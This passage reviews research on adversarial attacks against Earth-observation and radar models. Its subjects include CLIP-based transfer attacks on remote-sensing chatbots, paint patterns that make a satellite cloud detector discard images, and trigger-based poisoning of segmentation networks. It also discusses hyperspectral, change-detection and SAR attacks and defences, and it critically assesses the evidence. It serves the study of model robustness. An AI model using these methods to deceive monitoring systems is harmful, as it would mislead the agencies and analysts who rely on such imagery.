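Irvin and colleagues describe the encoder of TEOChat, which can compare images from several dates, as a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 and note that the model is "not pre-trained on EO [Earth-observation] imagery". The configuration file in Hugging Face's *Upload LlavaLlamaForCausalLM* more specifically lists the image encoder from LanguageBind, a project that linked text to video, sound and other kinds of data. Video-LLaVA also used LanguageBind (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2023, *Video-LLaVA*). Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *LanguageBind*, started their encoders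 from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and adapted them with LoRA. TEOChat's encoder is therefore probably still close to an OpenCLIP model trained on everyday images.

Both victims thus use an L/14 encoder from the CLIP family, and *GeoThreat*'s surrogates include one too. It is unclear whether the weights are identical, because a copy of OpenCLIP's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists separately trained versions of L/14, and *GeoThreat* does not specify which one the attack used. ITRA's *Load Pretrained Multi-modal Weights* lists H/14 and g/14 as OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images.

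The single-encoder results partly match the origins of the models' encoders. With UCM targets, L/14 was the best surrogate for LLaVA-1.5 and GeoChat, which both use OpenAI's L/14. H/14 was the best for TEOChat, whose encoder came from OpenCLIP. But H/14 was also the best for InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, so it may just be a stronger surrogate overall.

If GeoChat and the surrogate share nearly the same weights, AttackVLM's 11.0% and 20.8% from L/14 look low. One reason may be that GeoChat enlarges the 224-pixel image to 504 pixels, which changes how the perturbation lines up with the patches. Another possible reason is that GeoChat passes only the 1,296 patch tokens to its language model, so an attack on the class token affects the answer only to the extent that it also changes the patch tokens. TEOChat's configuration also selects patch tokens, from the second-to-last layer.

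Zhang and colleagues' attack on L/14, with a budget of 8/255, successfully changed captions for 55.4% of everyday photographs on LLaVA, which contains an L/14 encoder, compared with 41.2% on InternVL3 and 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL. The models also differ in other ways, so these results give only a rough idea of how much a shared encoder helps. Shared weights are not essential, since GeoThreat also worked on GPT-5-mini, whose encoder OpenAI has not published.

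GeoThreat measures how well attacks transfer from one general-purpose encoder to another on overhead images. It provides almost no evidence about Prithvi or SatMAE, which learned different features from different images by a different method. It does show that an agency gains little protection by choosing a remote-sensing chatbot that keeps a public CLIP encoder.

Irvin and colleagues kept their CLIP encoder because it outperformed one trained on overhead images, from a project called SkyScript. After one round of training with an adjustable connector, accuracy on a scene-classification test was 71.7% with CLIP and 68.3% with SkyScript. The scores for classifying building damage were 47.2 and 40.8, respectively. They think CLIP did better partly because the language model had already learned to work with a CLIP encoder. The two versions would make a useful pair of victim models for GeoThreat,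 since they differ mainly in the encoder.

### Encoders that learned from overhead images

Su, Han and colleagues (2026) come closer to that test in *AirflowAttack*. They optimised one pattern resembling turbulent warm air on an OpenAI CLIP B/32 encoder that they had fine-tuned on infrared images. They added it to 9,720 test images and counted how often an encoder's top scene label changed, whether or not the original label was correct. The table compares this pattern with unoptimised stripe noise.

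| Encoder | Stripe noise (%) | Optimised pattern (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP B/32, the surrogate | 39.5 | 54.2 | 14.7 |
| OpenCLIP B/32 | 38.3 | 47.9 | 9.6 |
| OpenAI CLIP L/14 | 28.2 | 38.3 | 10.1 |
| RemoteCLIP B/32 | 41.3 | 50.6 | 9.3 |
| GeoRSCLIP B/32 | 37.8 | 51.7 | 13.9 |

The optimised pattern transferred to RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP even though both were trained on overhead images. In Su and colleagues' figures, its advantage over ordinary noise was largest on the surrogate, and slightly smaller on RemoteCLIP than on OpenCLIP. These figures don't support their suggestion that this training made the encoders more sensitive, which rests on the advantage being largest for RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP. GeoRSCLIP was also more vulnerable than RemoteCLIP in Han and colleagues' test with artificial clouds, so the difference between those two encoders may be real.

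The perturbation budget was 100/255, or 39% of the full brightness range, so unoptimised noise of the same strength would probably have caused most of the label changes. Su and colleagues selected "infrared" images by discarding files whose names or metadata mentioned RGB, so the remaining images may not be infrared. Because RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP were first trained on everyday images, the result provides little evidence about encoders trained only on satellite data.

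### Newer models and smaller budgets

The models attacked in GeoThreat date from 2023 to 2025. The best evidence on a later model comes from Zhang and colleagues, who attacked GPT-5.4 with perturbations built on three CLIP encoders. On everyday photographs, the attacks succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% on the older GPT-4o and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The perturbation budget was half of GeoThreat's, but any sufficiently wrong caption counted as a success, which is much easier to achieve than a specific caption chosen by the attacker. Newer commercial models are evidently vulnerable to CLIP-based attacks, but their resistance to targeted attacks on overhead images has not been measured.

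A single fixed pattern, like those used in neuron manipulation, can also push many different images towards a chosen class. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used one CLIP model to make such a pattern for a class specified in text. They report success rates of up to 80% on vision-language models such as GPT-4 and Claude-3.5. Their main datasets contain everyday pictures, so the result may not carry over to overhead images.

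As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to GeoThreat or an independent rerun of its experiments. Its developers planned to release their code only after the paper was accepted. A rerun should include perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, since the paper reports only 16/255, and could also attack Min and colleagues' RemoteShield model.

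## Experiments on models that read many bands or two dates

The attacks built on ImageNet and CLIP models mostly altered three-band images from a single date. Many geospatial foundation models read more bands or dates. Prithvi reads six bands on up to four dates, and *HyperSIGMA* reads hundreds of bands. Since at least 2021, researchers have attacked models that take such inputs, but nearly all of those models were task-specific. The results show how extra bands and dates can change an attack, but not how a pretrained encoder would respond.

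Whether extra bands help the defender seems to depend mainly on how freely the attacker can alter them. Comparing the studies' attack budgets requires converting them to the same units.

### Converting a budget into reflectance

Reflectance is the fraction of incoming light that a surface sends back. In visible light, it is close to 0 for deep water and close to 1 for fresh snow. The budget ε usually applies to rescaled pixel values. If the software maps reflectances from r_min to r_max onto the range 0 to 1, then

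largest change in reflectance = ε × (r_max − r_min).

An ε of 16/255 is about 0.063 of the model's input range. If that range is 0 to 0.3 in reflectance, ε allows a change of 0.019. If the range is 0 to 1, it allows a change of 0.063, which is more than the total reflectance of dark water.

For models such as Clay that divide each band by its standard deviation, the change in reflectance is ε times the standard deviation. Sentinel-2 products store reflectance multiplied by 10,000, so the 400 raw units for blue and 650 for near infrared in Clay's template equal 0.040 and 0.065 in reflectance.

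| Scaling of the model's input | Largest change in reflectance when ε is 16/255 |
|---|---|
| Reflectance from 0 to 1 | 0.063 |
| Reflectance from 0 to 0.3 | 0.019 |
| Standard deviation of 0.065 (near infrared) | 0.0041 |
| Standard deviation of 0.040 (blue) | 0.0025 |

The largest of these changes is 25 times the smallest. A budget of 16/255 in one paper can allow a smaller change in reflectance than 8/255 in another, if the first model reads reflectances from 0 to 0.3 and the second from 0 to 1.

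Some processing makes the conversion between pixel values and light uneven within a single image. *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models* (Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) converted 16-bit satellite images to 8 bits with a gamma correction of 2.2, a curve that normally brightens dark pixels. On such a curve, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the same small step in pixel value represents about five times as much light at 0.8 as at 0.2.

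These differences matter because damage can rise steeply with the budget. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025), one of the attacks tested on Pavia University, a hyperspectral image of an Italian campus, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 98.4% to 80.5% with an ε of 0.01, and to 40.5% with an ε of 0.03. The two reflectance ranges above differ by slightly more than this factor of three, so a reader who assumes the wrong range could badly misjudge a model's robustness.

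### Paint that a satellite mistakes for cloud

Some satellites run a neural network on board to decide which images to send to the ground. CloudScout, a network built for the European nanosatellite PhiSat-1, labels each image cloudy or clear, and the satellite discards the cloudy ones. Someone who causes the network to label a cloud-free place cloudy could therefore keep images of that place out of the archive.

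In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues rebuilt CloudScout from its published description and trained it on Sentinel-2 images. The detector reads the ordinary blue band, near infrared and a violet-blue band meant for studying coastal haze. People looking at the image see blue, green and red, so a pattern can blend in with its surroundings to the eye while imitating cloud in the two bands that only the detector reads.

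The researchers designed the pattern to be painted. They measured the reflectance of 80 exterior paints, converted each measurement to 13 values (one per Sentinel-2 band) and required every pixel of the pattern to be a mixture of these paints. The attacker can then alter every band, but not independently. Suppose one paint has a reflectance of 0.1 in blue and 0.2 in near infrared, and another has 0.8 and 0.7. Mixing them equally gives 0.45 in both bands, but no mixture of the two gives 0.1 in blue and 0.7 in near infrared.

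The test used 400 images that the detector had labelled clear. The pattern measured 100 by 100 pixels, or about 4% of each image.

| Pattern | Images still labelled clear (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Any values in any band | 3 |
| Any mixture of the 80 paints | 12 |
| Mixtures close to an existing paint | 19 |
| The same, camouflaged as hills | 28 |
| The same, camouflaged as desert | 37 |

Each restriction cost the attacker something, but even the camouflaged patterns fooled the detector on most images.

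Du and colleagues then gave the detector all 13 bands and optimised a new pattern against it. When the pattern used mixtures close to existing paints, 96% of images kept their correct label, compared with 19% for the three-band detector. The figures for two larger three-band networks were only 38% and 25%, so adding bands improved robustness far more than adding size. The 13-band detector was slightly less accurate at ordinary cloud detection.

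The researchers suggest that biasing 13 bands at once is harder than biasing fewer. Paint also has almost no effect in one Sentinel-2 band, near 1,375 nanometres, because water vapour absorbs nearly all of that light before it can reach the ground and return. The ground therefore looks black in this band, while high cloud looks bright. The 13-band detector may have learned to use this difference, although the experiment did not test for it.

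The protection may not extend to an attacker who edits the image file, who can change the water-vapour band as easily as any other. Du and colleagues did not test an unrestricted pattern on the 13-band detector. All their tests were digital, partly because the full pattern would cover 4 km² of ground.

### Adding near infrared to colour

Bishoff and colleagues asked a similar question about networks that label each pixel as foliage, building, water and so on. They compared four networks, of which one reads colour images, one reads only near infrared, and two read both. Of the two that read both, the early-fusion network stacks the four bands into a single input, while the late-fusion network processes colour and near infrared separately and joins the results near the end.

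Their attack was data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training images instead of the image under analysis. In two versions, the attacker added a small black line or square to a tenth of the training images and relabelled the foliage in them as buildings. The trained network then mistook foliage for buildings whenever the shape appeared. In a third version, the attacker left the labels unchanged but covered buildings with a picture of foliage, so the network learned to classify that foliage as a building.

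The researchers also tested clean networks with simulated snow and haze. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true regions, then the share of targeted pixels given the attacker's label, both as percentages.

| Input | Overlap, clean | Overlap, snow | Overlap, haze | Attack success, line | Attack success, square | Attack success, foliage picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 76.1 | 46 | 47 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 90.5 |
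| Near infrared | 75.7 | 60 | 67 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 88.9 |
| Both, early fusion | 76.9 | 65 | 61 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 90.1 |
| Both, late fusion | 76.4 | 50 | 53 | 93.7 | 92.8 | 91.1 |

Bishoff and colleagues conclude that adding near infrared improves accuracy but reduces adversarial robustness. The differences are too small and inconsistent to support this. Late fusion was slightly harder to poison than colour alone when the attacker used the square, and early fusion was slightly harder when the attacker used the foliage picture. It is safer to conclude that near infrared made no difference. The network that read only near infrared was about as easy to poison as the others, so the attacker's shapes were evidently visible in that band too.

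Near infrared helped in bad weather, especially with early fusion. Part of this benefit came from the simulation, which made haze weaker and snow 40% dimmer in near infrared than in visible light. Both choices are physically reasonable, but the size of the benefit depends on them. The benefit also varied by class. In snow, early fusion raised the overlap for foliage from 27% to 63%, but in haze it lowered the overlap for water from 38% to 25%.

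These experiments provide little evidence about small perturbations to a finished image, but they suggest that an extra band is useful when the network has learned to rely on it and the disturbance is weak in that band.

### Adversarial training with hundreds of bands

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial training protects hyperspectral image classifiers. They used four well-known scenes and let the attacker change every band by up to 8/255.

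The researchers first applied adversarial training to six existing networks, several of them designed to resist attacks. Accuracy under 50-step PGD rose for every network on every scene, by 1 to 20 percentage points, with an average gain of 9.

They then trained a ResNet-18 once with standard adversarial training and once with a version that gives extra weight to rare classes and to classes whose spectra resemble those of other classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

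| Scene | Standard, no attack | Standard, PGD | Standard, AutoAttack | Weighted, no attack | Weighted, PGD | Weighted, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia University | 97.1 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 97.9 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| Washington DC | 88.1 | 77.9 | 77.8 | 98.0 | 89.9 | 89.5 |
| Houston | 92.5 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 94.9 | 52.0 | 31.6 |
| Salinas | 87.2 | 86.4 | Not run | 89.4 | 87.7 | Not run |

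On Houston, the weighting raised accuracy by 18 points under PGD but by only 4 under AutoAttack. Much of the apparent gain was therefore resistance to one kind of attack. On Salinas, PGD barely lowered accuracy, but the researchers could not run AutoAttack because it needed too much memory, so the scene with the smallest loss was also tested less stringently.

Adversarial training also pushed many errors into a single class. On Pavia University, the network mistook many other kinds of land for meadows. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between the average spectra of different classes. For spectra a and b, treated as lists of numbers, it is

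angle = arccos( a · b / ( |a| |b| ) ).

The angle between two spectra measures how much their shapes differ, regardless of overall brightness. Attacks reduced the average angle between meadows and the other classes from 65° to 50°, and between bare soil and the others from 71° to 54°. The classes became harder to tell apart, and attacked bare soil looked more like vegetation.

The researchers link the concentration of errors to the large number of closely related bands, because they did not see it on two sets of optical images, EuroSAT and SAT-4. Class size is another possible cause. Meadows are by far the largest class in Pavia University, and most errors on Salinas also went to its largest class, whereas EuroSAT's classes are similar in size.

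The transfer study, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification*, gives some support to that explanation. In it, a one-step attack with an ε of 0.03 left a VGG-11 correct on 59.6% of Pavia University's pixels, but its accuracy was only 16.6% when each class counted equally. Accuracy had fallen close to zero on the small classes, which have little effect on the overall figure.

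### Hiding objects in every band

Zhang and colleagues noticed that attacked spectra zigzag between neighbouring bands, while natural spectra are usually smooth. A defender could look for the zigzag or smooth it away. An attacker can respond by penalising roughness when computing the perturbation, as Lin and colleagues did in their attack on anomaly detectors.

The method alters every band, 64 in one scene and just over 200 in each of the other four. It compresses the spectra into the few dimensions that hold most of the variation, then reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels in those dimensions. It gives extra weight to pixels far from the average, because they are most likely to be the objects that need hiding. It also adds some variation outside those dimensions to create decoys.

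Lin and colleagues tested the perturbation on ten detectors it was not built to fool. They measured the relative fall in AUC, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.76 counts as 20%.

| Version of the attack | Average fall in AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 16.3 |
| Without decoys | 11.2 |
| Without reducing differences between pixels | 0.3 |
| Without the penalty on roughness | 43.5 |

Keeping the perturbation smooth weakened the attack by more than half, but the rough version left conspicuous patterns. Denoising the image did not reliably remove the smooth perturbation. The average fall grew to 26.4% after denoising, mostly because of one scene where it rose from 10.8% to 53.1%. On two other scenes, denoising reduced the fall slightly.

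The detector built on HyperSIGMA had a higher average AUC than any of the ten on clean images, but it fell below eight of them under attack. Although the earlier doubt about its training labels still applies, its high AUC on clean images did not predict the drop.

These detectors read hundreds of bands but were still vulnerable to an attacker who could alter every band. It is unclear how an attacker would do this outside a computer. Lin and colleagues imagine a ground station transmitting the perturbation, but they only added it to image files. They also minimised the perturbation's total energy instead of setting an ε, so its strength cannot be compared directly with the other budgets.

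### Altering one date to damage another

When a model compares images from two dates, an attacker can choose which image to alter. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (August 2026), Yu, Xu and Ghamisi attacked six task-specific networks that map what changed between two images and what it changed into. These included convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba models, a newer design that processes image patches as a sequence. The four datasets covered cities, cropland and dry land at ground sample distances from 0.1 to 30 m. All the images had three visible bands, so the experiments did not test the effect of extra bands.

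Each network makes one change map and a land-cover map for each date. The final output keeps the land-cover labels only where the change map shows a change. If a field became a building, the correct output is "field" for the first date and "building" for the second. Where nothing changed, it is "no change" for both dates.

The attack was 10-step PGD with an ε of 2/255, much smaller than in most of the transfer studies. The table shows the relative fall in the F-score for the final labels, averaged over the four datasets. The F-score falls when the network misses a change, reports one that didn't happen, or gives a change the wrong land cover.

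| Network | First image altered: fall for first date (%) | First image altered: fall for second date (%) | Second image altered: fall for first date (%) | Second image altered: fall for second date (%) | Both altered: overall fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | 85 | 36 | 35 | 83 | 85 |
| EGMSNet | 88 | 30 | 25 | 82 | 90 |
| BGSNet | 84 | 52 | 49 | 88 | 89 |
| CPGNet | 91 | 46 | 41 | 89 | 90 |
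| ChangeMamba | 90 | 32 | 27 | 89 | 90 |
| FoBa | 87 | 59 | 58 | 82 | 85 |

Altering one image harmed the labels for its own date most, but it also lowered the score for the unaltered date by 25% to 59%.

This damage can spread through the change map. If an attacker alters the first image so that the field already looks like a building, the network still recognises the building in the second image but detects no change. The final label for the second date then becomes "no change", even though the attacker did not alter that image. The networks also combine information from the two images before making their maps, so an altered image can affect the other date's land-cover map directly.

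This could make old images attractive targets. An agency may compare one archived reference image with many later ones, so altering that image could spoil every comparison.

Prithvi's encoder lets patches from different dates influence one another, so an altered image could also change the embeddings of patches from the other dates. But three clean images might give the model enough evidence to outweigh one altered image. The two-date experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

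### Wrong labels on a plausible change map

When Yu and colleagues altered both images to damage the final labels, the score for those labels fell by 85% to 90%, but the score for the change map fell by only 23% to 32%. An analyst could therefore see a believable map of where things had changed but be misled about what had happened there.

Suppose 100 pixels changed. Before the attack, the network flags 80 of them and assigns the correct land cover to 75. After the attack, it still flags 70 but assigns the wrong land cover to 68 of those. The attack removes only an eighth of the correct detections in the change map, but it reduces the number of correct final labels from 75 to 2.

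Erasing the change as well would add little to the attack, because a wrong land-cover label already makes the final answer wrong. The loss may even discourage it. The researchers multiplied each land-cover score by the change score, so a high change score can make a wrong land-cover label count for more.

The change map was vulnerable when attacked directly, with its score falling by 70% to 86%. The original attack also caused some serious failures that are not visible in the averages. On the cropland dataset, HRSCD4 reported false changes in 67% of the unchanged area, and FoBa missed 44% of the real changes it had previously found. A defence that checks only whether the change map looks reasonable would miss many wrong labels, and one that protects only the labels would leave the change map open to attack.

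### Transfer between change-detection networks

When Yu and colleagues applied an attack to a different network, the final score fell by an average of 4.4%, compared with 88.1% when the attacker had access to the victim's own network.

Attacks transferred better between networks of the same type, lowering the score by an average of 10.5%, compared with 2.9% between different types. The largest fall was 26.6%, when attacks built on CPGNet were applied to BGSNet, which has the same encoder design. Attacks built on BGSNet lowered CPGNet's score by 12.8%. But attacks between the two convolutional networks, which are also of the same type, lowered the score by about 1% or less.

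The low average is weak evidence of safety. The researchers used plain PGD, without the random transformations or multiple surrogates that improved transfer in other studies, and their budget was 2/255, compared with 16/255 in the ImageNet and CLIP attacks on overhead images. Two change-detection systems built on the same frozen public encoder would also have more in common than CPGNet and BGSNet, because they would share the encoder's weights as well as its design. Attacks might therefore transfer between them considerably better than the average suggests.

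## Experiments on radar image recognition

Nearly all the attacks described so far altered images made from reflected sunlight. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own microwaves, so it also works at night and through cloud. Armed forces use it to find and identify vehicles, ships and aircraft. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) points out that people find radar images hard to read. Users therefore depend on software to interpret them, and an attacker has less need to keep a change subtle.

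### How a radar forms an image

The radar flies past a scene, sending out pulses and recording the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Software then combines the echoes received at many points along the flight path, so that a short antenna performs like a much longer one and the image becomes sharper in the direction of flight. In the direction of the beam, the smallest separation the radar can resolve is

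c / (2B),

where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies in each pulse. The radar that Lemeire and colleagues simulated has a B of 591 MHz, which gives about 0.25 m.

Each pixel adds up the echoes from everything in its patch of ground:

brightness = | Σₖ aₖ exp( −4πi rₖ / λ ) |,

where aₖ is the strength of echo k, rₖ is the distance to its source and λ is the wavelength, about 3.1 cm for this radar. Two equal echoes that arrive in step double the brightness. If one of the two objects moves 0.8 cm further away, its round trip grows by half a wavelength and the echoes cancel. Blades of grass lie at random distances, so even a uniform field looks grainy. This grain, called speckle, is stronger on brighter surfaces.

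Flat metal usually reflects a pulse away from the radar, but surfaces that meet at right angles send it straight back. A vehicle therefore appears as a cluster of bright points, with a shadow behind it where the pulses do not reach. The points brighten and fade as the viewing angle changes, and a network has to recognise the vehicle from their pattern.

PGD can change each pixel independently, but real radar echoes don't vary that way. The echo from a single object spreads over neighbouring pixels in a pattern set by the radar, and an object in shadow returns no echo. There may be no object that would brighten one pixel and darken the next as a PGD perturbation can. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) calls pixel-wise perturbations "less relevant to SAR imaging" and presents an attack based on a model of scattering points. Even that method can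 put points in shadow, as Lemeire and colleagues note. These physical limits don't restrict an attacker who can edit the image file.

### Warping the image

Most of the experiments use MSTAR, a set of radar images that US defence agencies collected in the 1990s. The images cover ten types of military vehicle, and each shows one vehicle on grass, near the centre of the frame.

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) warps MSTAR images instead of adding a pattern to them. It places nine control points on each image, one on the vehicle and eight on the ground around it, and uses gradients to find shifts of these points that raise the network's loss. The rest of the image stretches smoothly to follow. The ground can move further than the vehicle, which keeps most of its shape.

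The attacker had complete knowledge of each of the eight victim networks. On average, the warp made them misclassify 78.6% of the images they had first classified correctly, compared with 73.0% for PGD and 74.1% for the best of the other attacks. The researchers also tested three defences on a ResNet. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Voting over noisy copies | JPEG compression |
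|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 64.5 | 45.7 | 64.0 | 61.4 |
| PGD | 79.1 | 48.3 | 77.0 | 46.2 |
| Warping | 81.7 | 63.0 | 79.7 | 78.6 |

Adversarial training with PGD prepares a network for changes in pixel values, so it helped less against a change in geometry. Compression removes fine patterns but leaves a smooth warp almost intact.

Zhang and colleagues worked only with image files. They say that producing such a warp in a real radar image remains difficult, though deceptive jamming might offer a way. A related paper, *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026), describes an attack modelled on electronic jamming, but its physical use is also only a possibility so far.

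### Robustness that comes from the background

Zhang and colleagues argue that a radar classifier can look robust for a bad reason, and they call this "negative robustness". If a network identifies a tank partly from the grass around it, an attack that disturbs the tank may not change the answer. Their heat maps show a network focusing more on the background than on the vehicle.

This does not fully explain their results, because PGD also changes the background and should be able to exploit a network's reliance on it. The PGD attack may have been weak. The one-step attack beat it on three of the eight networks, which should rarely happen if both use the same budget and PGD runs for long enough. A better-run PGD attack could close some of the warp's lead.

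The evidence for the reliance itself is stronger. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding ground each contributed to a network's score for the correct class. It used Shapley values. A region's Shapley value is the rise in the score when that region is revealed, averaged over every order of revealing the regions. Suppose the only regions are the vehicle and the ground, and the score is 0 with both hidden, 6 with the vehicle alone, 2 with the ground alone and 10 with both. The vehicle adds 6 if it is revealed first and 8 if it is revealed second, an average of 7. The ground adds 2 or 4, an average of 3, so its share is 30%.

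Across eight networks trained on MSTAR, the ground's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in the four largest it exceeded the vehicle's share. The ground is useful because its brightness relative to the vehicle differs between vehicle types and is similar in training and test images. When Li and colleagues randomised that ratio, the ground's share fell, but the larger networks still used the ground's texture.

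### Simulated reflectors and unknown viewing angles

An attacker who cannot reach the image file could place reflecting objects on or near a vehicle. Earlier simulations of this idea assumed that the attacker knew the direction from which the radar would look. Lemeire and colleagues dropped that assumption and searched for a single arrangement of reflectors that solves

maximise the average over viewing angles n of L( f( Iₙ + Rₙ ), y ),

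where Iₙ is the real MSTAR image from angle n, Rₙ is the simulated image of the reflectors from the same angle, f is the network and y is the correct label. They calculated how each reflector would return a pulse, then passed the echoes through the steps a real radar uses to form an image.

The experiments mainly attacked AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, which had 99.6% accuracy on clean ones. The attacker knew the network and the radar's specifications.

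| What the attacker knew about the viewing angle | Reflectors | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 40.7 |
| Nothing | 4 | 69.1 |
| Nothing | 8 | 82.2 |
| Nothing, with a random arrangement | 4 | 7.4 |
| Correct to within 45° | 1 | 47.3 |
| The exact angle | 1 | Up to 99.2 |

The 99.2% comes from testing on the same images that the researchers used to design the attack. Only this row matches the assumptions of earlier simulations, so the high success rates in those simulations may be weak evidence of how well an attack would work against a radar that approaches from an unexpected direction.

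The low rate for random arrangements suggests that extra bright points do little harm by themselves. But the random arrangements also had random tilts, which would have dimmed some of the reflectors. A fairer control would have varied only the reflectors' positions.

An arrangement designed for AConvNet had a success rate of 76.9% on AlexNet, an older network, which was higher than its rate on AConvNet itself. Arrangements designed for the other networks were less effective on networks they were not designed for, and MobileNetV2 was the most resistant.

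The simulation left out reflections between the vehicle and the reflectors, as well as cases where the vehicle would block the radar's view of a reflector. MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale, so the researchers had to assume how bright a reflector would look, and the success rates depend on that assumption. Some of the computed reflector positions might be impractical on a real vehicle, and the arrangement loses its effect if the vehicle moves relative to reflectors on the ground. Researchers have tried some visible-light attacks outdoors, but Lemeire and colleagues know of no physical demonstration against a radar.

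### Adversarial training for small processors

A satellite that recognises targets on board has little computing power, and adversarial training often calls for a larger network. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained networks adversarially and then shrank them to fit a programmable chip. Their method repeatedly removes the part of the network with the highest value of

predicted saving in hardware cost / importance to robustness,

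and stops when accuracy under attack has fallen by a set amount. A further round of adversarial training follows, and the software then stores most weights with 8 bits instead of 32.

They tested the networks on MSTAR and on five classes from FUSAR-Ship, a set of satellite radar images of ships. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Network | Full size, no attack | Full size, PGD | Shrunk, no attack | Shrunk, PGD |
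|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | Attn-CNN | 97.6 | 75.7 | 97.5 | 73.8 |
| MSTAR | AlexNet | 92.3 | 75.4 | 92.4 | 73.1 |
| MSTAR | Two-Stream | 94.8 | 83.8 | 94.1 | 82.5 |
| FUSAR-Ship | Attn-CNN | 54.5 | 42.4 | 52.8 | 40.7 |
| FUSAR-Ship | AlexNet | 45.0 | 39.0 | 44.6 | 39.0 |
| FUSAR-Ship | Two-Stream | 52.1 | 41.8 | 51.4 | 41.3 |

Shrinking the networks reduced their robustness only slightly, even though AlexNet on MSTAR went from 228 MB to 12.5 MB. The ship results are a weaker test because the networks were wrong on about half of the images before any attack.

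The attacker in these tests had the networks' weights, which contain the adversarial training, and in that sense knew of the defence. But the attack was 20-step PGD with an ε of 8/255, and the networks had trained on 10-step PGD with the same ε, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to warps or added reflectors. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the warp still fooled a PGD-trained network 63% of the time.

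### Voting over redrawn views

Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, changed the classifier's input without modifying the classifier. A generative model takes the possibly attacked image and produces images of the same vehicle as the radar would see it from other angles. The classifier labels each generated image, and the most common label becomes the final prediction. An adversarial pattern tuned to the original pixels is unlikely to survive in the generated images.

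The table compares this with randomised smoothing, an older defence that classifies copies of the image with random noise added and takes a vote. The scatterer attacks add simulated bright points. OTSA places them on the vehicle, while SMGAA generates them with the 2022 scattering model. The figures are percentage accuracy on MSTAR.

| Attack | No defence | Noisy copies | One redrawn view | Ten redrawn views |
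|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 99.5 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 44.0 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 95.5 |
| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.4 | 94.2 |
| OTSA, one point | 59.2 | 62.9 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| OTSA, three points | 30.5 | 27.6 | 75.3 | 85.6 |
| SMGAA, one point | 53.9 | 60.3 | 81.5 | 91.6 |

Most of the protection comes from redrawing the image once, and voting over ten views adds roughly another 10 percentage points.

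The undefended classifier seems unusually fragile. The noise in the second column has a standard deviation of 0.002, about half a brightness level on the 8-bit scale, yet it raised clean accuracy by more than 9 points. Noise five times as strong cut accuracy to 29%. Randomised smoothing normally uses a classifier trained on noisy images. Judging by these figures, this one seems not to have been, which would make the comparison unfair to the older defence. The fragility may also come from how the software scales brightness. A few points in a radar image are far brighter than the rest, so if the brightest is set to 1, the grass may be close to 0, and a change of 0.005 could be large relative to its value. The same problem makes it hard to compare these budgets with ARMOR's 8/255.

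The percentages in different columns also seem to be based on different numbers of images. Brignac and colleagues describe a test set of 500 images, but most of the defended results fit a total of 550. The undefended results under attack fit a total of 495, or 90% of 550, so they appear to leave out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Counting every image would lower the 44.0% to 39.6%, but the gain from redrawing would still be large.

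Brignac and colleagues built these attacks on the undefended classifier and left to future work an attacker who knows of the defence and optimises against the whole system. Such an attacker could look for a perturbation that makes the generator draw the wrong vehicle in every view, so 94% is an upper limit and the result could be much lower. The defence also has to generate an image for every vote, which would be slow on a satellite.

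### What a small set of vehicle images cannot show

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies on radar target recognition still rely on the MSTAR dataset. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) uses it for a newer kind of model, which answers questions about radar images.

Networks now reach about 99% accuracy on MSTAR, but under very easy conditions. Lemeire and colleagues used images that show each vehicle type in the same physical scene from different angles. Zhang and colleagues split MSTAR at random, so their test set probably includes images very similar to the training images, with the same vehicle on the same grass.

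Liu and colleagues collected a harder set of 194,324 images, showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland and two kinds of open ground. They fine-tuned the radar foundation model SARATR-X and nine other classifiers on it, and tested them without any adversarial attacks. SARATR-X scored 96.4% when the training and test images came from the same mix of conditions. When it was trained on open ground and tested in the other three scenes, it scored 19.5% overall and 2.7% in woodland, about the same as guessing. When the test images showed the vehicles from directions missing from the training set, its accuracy was 26.4%.

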